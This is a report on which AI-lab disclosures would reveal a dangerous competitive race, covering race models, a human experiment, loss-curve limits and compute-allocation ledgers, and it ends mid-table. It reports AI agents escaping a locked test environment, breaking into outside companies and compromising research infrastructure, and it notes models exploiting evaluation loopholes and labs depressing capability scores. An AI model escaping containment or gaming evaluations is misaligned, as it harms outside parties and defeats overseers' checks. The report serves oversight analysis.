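# What lab disclosures would let outsiders detect a dangerous competitive race

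## What a dangerous race is and how it would show from outside

A handful of companies, often called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These labs compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips. The competition becomes dangerous when labs give up safety work to keep pace with one another. The labs hold most of the evidence on whether this is happening, so governments, outside researchers and the public depend on what they disclose. Some disclosures would reveal a dangerous race early, and some only late. Others would reveal almost nothing, because a lab could easily make them look good.

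A training run produces a model, first by pretraining it on large amounts of data and then by further training such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Compute is the work that AI chips do, measured in operations or chip-hours. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and especially whether it has dangerous abilities such as helping someone break into computer networks. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Internal deployment is a lab's use of models for its own coding and research, often before any public release.

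A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which risks trigger which safeguards, or a halt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law. Evaluations sometimes change what labs do. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But a lab in a hurry can cut back on both testing, which takes time, and safeguards, which cost money.

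### Ordinary competition and a dangerous race

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. The panel gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities at the top of the list. It estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical countermeasures, the estimate was no longer above 10%. The experts evidently thought the problem both serious and tractable, but these are judgments, and no past frequency exists to check them against.

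The panel's working definition covers developers and states that rush systems out for advantage and so make unsafe releases more likely. That is too loose for detecting a race from outside, since haste has many causes. It is more useful to define a dangerous race as competition in which labs reduce safety effort *because of* what rivals do or what the labs expect them to do. A lab might neglect safety even without rivals, because its managers are careless or impatient or because most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the industry, separates these motives by splitting what it calls the racing hurdle into discounting (a preference for profits now over profits later), an externality (the share of the hazard that a firm imposes on others) and a contest part, which is the only one that depends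 on the wish to beat a rival.

Supervision or liability aimed at one company can fix that company's carelessness. But if a race is causing the danger, the same measure leaves the competitive pressure in place, and the company that complies falls behind its rivals.

Rivalry does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. It also says that if competitive pressure did harm, it would affect evaluation, access, safety margins, the timing of deployment and the willingness to coordinate. Whether it does so has to be shown case by case.

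Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to look responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this story, and in the same essay he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". But the mechanism is plausible, and it complicates detection. Labs that watch each other closely, copy each other and hurry may be in an ordinary market or in a dangerous race, and the difference is whether safety work suffers.

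### What people inside the labs report

In July 2026, employees of the competing labs signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In the version with 1,171 signatures, they wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

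Senior staff also signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. The list grew quickly, from 1,134 names on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to more than 1,200 two days later (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

The statement is good evidence that the pressure exists, because people at rival firms, with different commercial interests, describe the same thing about their own employers. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure has already reduced safety. It describes conditions in which a dangerous race would be likely, but it doesn't report that any lab has shortened its tests, moved staff off safety work or waived one of its own rules.

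Some signatories also have interests of their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Amodei followed in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has reasons to want the field frozen that have little to do with safety. Karpf nonetheless agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely.

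One event from the same month suggests that the pressure has limits and that a lab can pause alone, at least after a serious incident. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. Axios may therefore have been wrong to call the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on even if the other stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economics paper that quotes the exchange, shows that both situations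 can arise from one model. A firm keeps going regardless of its rival when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits from further development, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

If the heads of the labs mean what they say, they are in the high-risk case, where their beliefs about each other determine the outcome. A lab may then cut corners because of what it expects a rival to do, before the rival has done anything an outsider could observe.

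### Why a narrow lead is a warning sign

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why a lab that values safety would give some of it up even while it is ahead, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

In one model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

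Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D* (Armstrong and colleagues write Δ). The leader wants *s* as high as possible, because *s* is its chance of success. What holds it back is that the runner-up can overtake by dropping precautions. Against a leader at safety level *s*, the runner-up has to go just below *s* − *D*, since it must make up the whole gap in capability by cutting safety. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

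*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *es* = *D*, and so

*s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by trying to overtake it.

When enmity (*e*) is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. (The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking at that level, because it would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the same as the half of 0.4 it gets by staying behind.) With a lead of 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take full precautions. Enmity matters as much as the lead. At a lead of 0.2, raising *e* to 1 halves the safety level to 0.2, and lowering *e* to 0.25 doubles it to 0.8.

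The leader in this example gives up safety merely because someone is close behind. Nobody is reckless, and the runner-up never takes the lead. A narrow lead among the top labs is therefore a warning sign even before any lab has visibly cut back on safety. Outsiders can partly observe this lead, since public tests show how close the best released models are, though not how close the unreleased ones are.

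Crowding makes matters worse. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and *e* is 0.5, the paper's formula for the same full-information case gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five, because the first and second of five tend to be closer together. (In most versions of the model, letting teams learn each other's capabilities adds to the danger.)

The model may not describe real labs well, for three reasons. Its units are abstract, so nobody can say whether the gap between two real labs is 0.2 or 0.02 on a scale where taking full precautions sets a lab back by 1. It gives the whole prize to one winner, but a real lab in second place still sells a great deal. It also has teams choose only once, which *Racing to Ruin* criticises because they can't watch a rival and respond.

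*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by the same two economists, models a race with repeated moves. Two firms continuously choose their speed, from a full stop to a full race, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last, and they pace themselves. At intermediate levels either pattern can persist, and in the pacing pattern two firms that are exactly level both hold back, as long as they are not too far beyond what safety knowledge supports. A tie is therefore compatible with mutual restraint, which the 2013 formula does not allow for. A narrow lead should raise suspicion, but outsiders need evidence about the labs' conduct to tell whether they are racing.

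### An experiment on how people race

Both models assume calculating players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tests how people actually behave in a simplified race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved the player's company one step forward, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more within the round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player further ahead won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

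Playing Unsafe exposed the winner, but no one else, to a possible setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

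The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data, so they could not choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. Those predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than players who faced 60%; both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of decisions. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. Players who faced a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often, in 64% of decisions.

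The paper's findings about racing come from exploratory analyses that followed these null results, so they are hypotheses for a further experiment to test. The better supported one is that players react to their opponent's last move. In the main regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by between 1.8 and 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65% to 70%. Another regression, of the type registered in advance, gave each pair its own baseline. The multiplier then fell to about 1.3 and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent reaction may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

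The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, and it doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just played Safe, falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed when a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

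Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can show how unsafe behaviour varied within a competition, but it cannot show whether competition increases it. The result is also harder to apply to labs because the players risked their own small winnings, whereas a failure at a frontier lab could hurt everyone else.

Even with those caveats, the study suggests that a race would show more clearly in the sequence of moves than in the overall rate of Unsafe choices, because the rate alone is little help in explaining why people made them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when AI models played the game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to opponents and to their position in the race. The models sometimes understood the game poorly, so their motives are unclear, but the overall rate hides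 these differences whatever the motives. To see such reactions, an observer needs a dated record of moves.

### What an indicator has to do

In this report, an indicator is a quantity or event that outsiders can see or labs could report to them, and that is more likely under a dangerous race than under ordinary competition. The definition of a race and the evidence above imply four requirements.

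It should respond to rivals' moves. This follows from the word "because" in the definition. A lab that has always spent little on safety may be negligent, but its low spending is no evidence of a race. Suppose instead that a lab plans six weeks of testing and cuts them to two in the days after a rival's launch. That is evidence, and more so if it happens repeatedly. The direction of the response counts too, since a lab that adds a safeguard because its rival did so is in Amodei's race to the top. And because a lab can react to a move it merely expects, the date on which it decided something may be worth more than the date on which the public noticed. (Releases that cluster within days of each other are ambiguous for this reason: they may be reactions, or the labs may simply share a calendar.)

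A sign of a dangerous race should appear before the harm. Accidents are informative, but they are the last sign to appear. After the OpenAI break-ins, Amodei wrote that he worried a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This is one executive's worry, and the estimate may be very wrong. But if it is roughly right, a yearly report published some months after the year ends could come out after the race has done its damage.

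A disclosure should be comparable over time, because outsiders can only detect a lab's reaction to competition if they have measurements taken the same way before and after. This is hard in a field that moves so fast. A lab can widen its definition of "safety staff" from one year to the next without intending to mislead. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a clean result in 2026 may mean less than the same result did in 2024. Even a constant number of testing days can hide a decline if each new model can do more and so needs more testing.

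A disclosure used to detect a dangerous race should be hard to fake, because a lab in such a race has the strongest reason to look careful to regulators and the public. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) looks back on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams act for governments and AI companies. A race between the companies generally developed, and the players who ran them stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. This evidence comes from three facilitators' recollections of people playing a part, so it proves little about real executives. But real labs have the same incentive to look safe. Leaving out, delaying or reclassifying information to look safer or more compliant is called strategic under-reporting.

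These requirements conflict. The figures a lab can supply fastest are usually ones it compiles itself and nobody has checked, while audited figures are harder to manipulate but arrive later. No single disclosure is likely to do well on all four requirements, so it matters how useful an imperfect sign can be.

### How much one sign should change an outsider's mind

A sign's likelihood ratio measures how strongly the sign indicates a race. It is how often the sign appears when a race is on, divided by how often it appears when there is no race. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

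Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% belief that a dangerous race is under way, and that some sign, such as a sudden cut in testing time after a rival's release, appears in 60% of race periods and 20% of other periods. Out of 100 periods, the sign would appear in 18 of the 30 race periods and 14 of the 70 others. Since 18 of the 32 periods with the sign are race periods, seeing it should raise the outsider's belief to 56%. In odds form, the starting odds of 30 to 70 are multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%) to give 90 to 70.

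The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| What the outsider sees | How often in race periods | How often in other periods | Resulting belief in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Two independent signs of equal strength | 36% | 4% | 79% |
| Two signs that tend to occur together | 54% | 15% | 61% |
| One sign that labs often hide | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| No sign, with no hiding | 40% | 80% | 18% |
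| No sign, with frequent hiding | 75% | 80% | 29% |

Several mediocre disclosures can together give outsiders stronger evidence of a dangerous race than any one of them alone. If a sign appears in 60% of race periods and 20% of others, seeing it alone leaves the probability of a race close to 50%. Seeing a second sign of the same strength raises that probability to 79%, if the two are independent.

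Concealment makes a warning sign less informative and can make its absence misleading. If racing labs hide the sign so well that it appears in only 25% of race periods, seeing it raises an outsider's estimate of the chance of a race only from 30% to 35%. An outsider who does not know about the hiding will also read a clean record as good news and lower the estimate to 18%, when the correct figure is 29%. The indicator is then worse than useless, because it reassures people during a race. Resistance to faking therefore deserves a lot of weight. A polished figure that labs can manipulate may have a ratio close to 1, which would make it less informative than a rough but honest figure with a ratio of 3.

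The other requirements also affect the ratio. A sign tied to rivals' moves appears less often in quiet periods, which lowers the 20%. Estimating the percentages at all requires signs that are comparable over time. Nobody can yet estimate them with confidence, because there is no agreed list of past periods in which AI labs were or were not in a dangerous race. Outsiders will have to argue about rough magnitudes, and reasonable people may interpret the same sign quite differently.

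The 79% also depends heavily on the signs being independent, meaning that once we know whether a race is on, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. Many plausible signs aren't independent in this way. Suppose a lab brings forward a big product launch for ordinary commercial reasons, so it cuts testing time and moves safety researchers over to help with the launch. An outsider would then see two alarming signs that share one innocent cause.

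In the third row of the table, each sign alone still appears in 60% of race periods and 20% of others, but once the first has appeared, the second follows 90% of the time in a race and 75% of the time without one. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the estimated probability of a race from 56% to 61%. If the two signs always occurred together, the second would add no information. Concealment can produce the same overlap, because a lab that hides its haste will probably make every figure it controls look normal. A second sign is most informative when it comes from a different source, such as a supplier's records or staff testimony.

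## Training runs and the division of computing power

Labs need AI chips to build stronger models and to study whether those models are safe. Chips are expensive and draw a lot of power, and suppliers keep records of who buys or rents them, so a lab would find it harder to misstate its compute than its intentions. When Anthropic published some internal measurements in September 2026, it similarly described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

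A lab could report that a training run has passed a certain size. It could also publish how well its models predict text (pretraining loss), their combined score on many benchmarks (a capability index), or how it divides its compute among different kinds of work. Run size, loss and index scores measure how fast a lab is advancing. They are weak evidence of a dangerous race on their own, because a lab can advance fast without neglecting safety. The division of compute is more direct evidence, because it can show that safety work is getting a smaller share.

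### Notice that a run has passed a threshold

California's SB 53, one of the first laws on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Before a training run begins, a lab can forecast when it will pass this threshold by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The lab's notice needs to include only a date and the fact that the run has passed, or will pass, the threshold, so it reveals few commercial secrets.

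Such a notice would now miss some of the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. The count covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied there that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". A 10²⁶ notice might therefore still have flagged the biggest runs.

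Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just more compute. He also said that the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI paused some of its training after that incident, which happened in July. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their data.

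Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but it is unclear how long. If a lab's methods become ten times more efficient, it can train the equivalent of an old 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations, which cancels a tenfold cut in the threshold. A more basic problem is that labs in ordinary competition also train large models, so the likelihood ratio of a notice as evidence of a dangerous race is probably close to 1 wherever regulators set the threshold.

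The dates of training runs may be more useful than their size. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI that improves itself. Outsiders could confirm a delay like this if the lab had given a regulator the planned start date beforehand. The same record would show if a lab moved a run forward in the week after a rival's launch, and that change would be more suspicious than the run itself.

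### Pretraining loss curves

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To measure its loss, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

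A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

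Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

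Models may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on text from its own codebase. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

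Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return. This was a small example of what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which labs copy each other's good practices. But Kaplan also raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His main objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

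| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. According to Kaplan, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...".

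Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the measure. A lab subject to a limit would want its loss to make its model look worse than it is. Kaplan argues that the lab could do this by adjusting its training, at almost no cost and without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite, so its average loss would be infinite too. Auditors would easily catch this trick. They would find it harder to judge a lab that changed its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or began training its models to predict several tokens at once,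 since the lab might have good technical reasons for either change.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网 reports.

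Outsiders can't yet compare one lab's loss with another's either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 130 on the same passage, but one lab splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the labs will report losses of 1.00 and 0.72. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens would remove the discrepancy in this example. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the shape of OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI itself says its test set is small.

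Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An outsider who watched only this curve would have thought OpenAI was hardly advancing, when reasoning models were transforming the industry. The curve could also mislead under Pachocki's limits. Larsen and colleagues support the limits on balance, but they expect labs to keep discovering better training methods that the limits stop them from using. A flat curve would then hide a growing potential for a sudden jump.

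One advantage of loss figures over public tests is that labs can publish them for unreleased models. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model, and the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is its most capable internally deployed system. If labs used a common test set, outsiders could estimate how close the leading labs are to each other before they release their models. A narrow lead is a warning sign, although outsiders cannot tell from loss alone whether any lab has cut back on safety.

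### Capability-index trends

A capability index covers the whole of training, including reinforcement learning. The research institute Epoch AI maintains the best-known public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that testing specialists developed to compare people who have sat different exams. In a simple form of the model, a system with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of

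1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

where *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Researchers fit these numbers to results from many models and benchmarks at once, so they can place two models on one scale even if the models took only some of the same tests.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined, the one built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

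A single trend line for the whole industry can also hide what individual labs are doing. In a later comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), its pseudonymous author separated the trends by company and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many observers credit Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its researchers, but nostalgebraist suspects that the company simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. An index cannot show which explanation is right, or whether either company gave up safety work to go faster.

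Labs can also manipulate the scores. A lab that wants to impress customers can train its models to do well on the benchmarks. A lab near an agreed limit has the opposite incentive, and it could lower a model's scores by giving it too little time or too few tools during testing. Outsiders could repeat the tests on a released model, but not on one the lab keeps to itself.

Anthropic's internal index is even harder to check. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on an Anthropic system card, describes it as an adaptation of the public index that uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones. This does not undermine Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, because both scores come from the same index, but outsiders could not recalculate either score.

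Kaplan proposes that labs report a capability score alongside their loss, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs and verify the figures for models that nobody else can examine. But access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR had high-level access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

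### A ledger of compute

How a lab divides its compute is more closely tied to its safety effort than anything discussed so far. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a detailed system for reporting this division.

The lab would log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip and the chip-hours used, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. When a model answers requests from customers or staff, the log would also record the model and whether the results feed back into training.

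The lab would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sort the jobs using both AI and human classification. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has *any* positive effect on capabilities, even if it also benefits safety. This rule stops a lab from relabelling a project as safety work just because it has some safety benefit. It also means the other research category understates how much safety research a lab does.

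Every two weeks, the lab would publish the resulting split. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with invented figures:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In their matching example of a lab that is deliberately slowing down, capabilities work takes 20% of compute and serving customers takes 51%.

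The report would also explain the lab's methods, estimate the error rate and describe perhaps 30 projects that fall outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. A third-party auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the reports through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

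Fortnightly figures would be well suited to detecting a dangerous race. If the share of compute going to other research fell from 4% to 2% in the two reports after a rival's launch, outsiders could see when a rough measure of safety effort changed. They would also need the lab's total compute, because a lab that doubled its total while keeping its safety research constant would report the same fall without having cut anything.

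Misclassification could easily distort such a small category. By moving 4 of the 64 points from capabilities research to other research, a lab would change its capabilities share only slightly, from 64% to 60%, but would double its apparent spending on other research. The random sample offers some protection. If a fraction *f* of the compute in the sampled categories belongs elsewhere, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is misclassified is

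1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

This is 96% when *f* is 10%, but only 45% when *f* is 2%. Including a misclassified project in the sample helps only if a reader can recognise it from its description. That may be hard, because the lab writes the descriptions and because much research on making models follow instructions, for instance, also makes them more useful.

Dean and Larsen's other main worry is that a lab could use compute it doesn't report, by renting chips through another company or having a partner run experiments for it. Plenty of capacity is available to rent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a lab reports that capabilities research takes 20% of its compute, but secretly rents extra capacity equal to a fifth of its own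 and uses it all for that research. The lab is then using twice as much compute for capabilities research as it reports, and an auditor who examines only its own chips will find nothing wrong.

The two researchers concede that the basic version of their system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a lab that uses 66% of its compute on capabilities from one that uses 20%. But if the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to other research. The ledger would therefore be more useful for verifying a promised slowdown than for detecting a quiet cut in safety research.

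### What Anthropic has published

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the first real figures on how it divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research used about 12%.

The 6% is a share of research compute, while the 4% in Dean and Larsen's example is a share of all compute, so the two aren't directly comparable. Their 4% is also about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68), but their category excludes any safety work that improves capabilities, and Anthropic may have defined its category differently.

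The figure also covers only one week. Without earlier figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 6% was a rise or a fall, let alone whether a rival's move caused it. The company published the number about two months after that week, and nobody outside had verified it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed independent evaluators from several organisations and have them monitor such metrics. The July figure will become much more useful if the evaluators repeat the measurement by the same method, in weeks that Anthropic does not choose.

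### How OpenAI's compute moved in August

OpenAI has published figures that show why outsiders need to see all of a lab's compute. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so the pause interrupted work.

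The company imposed further restrictions on 7 August, after finding early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers had to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, their compute use for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while their use for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These three numbers are enough to work out what happened to the total. Let *A* be the compute for Astra-class models before the change and *B* the compute for all other models. The fall was 0.592*A* and the rise was 0.172*B*. Since the rise was 85% of the fall,

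0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

which gives *B* ≈ 2.93*A*. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the total. The table sets the original total at 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
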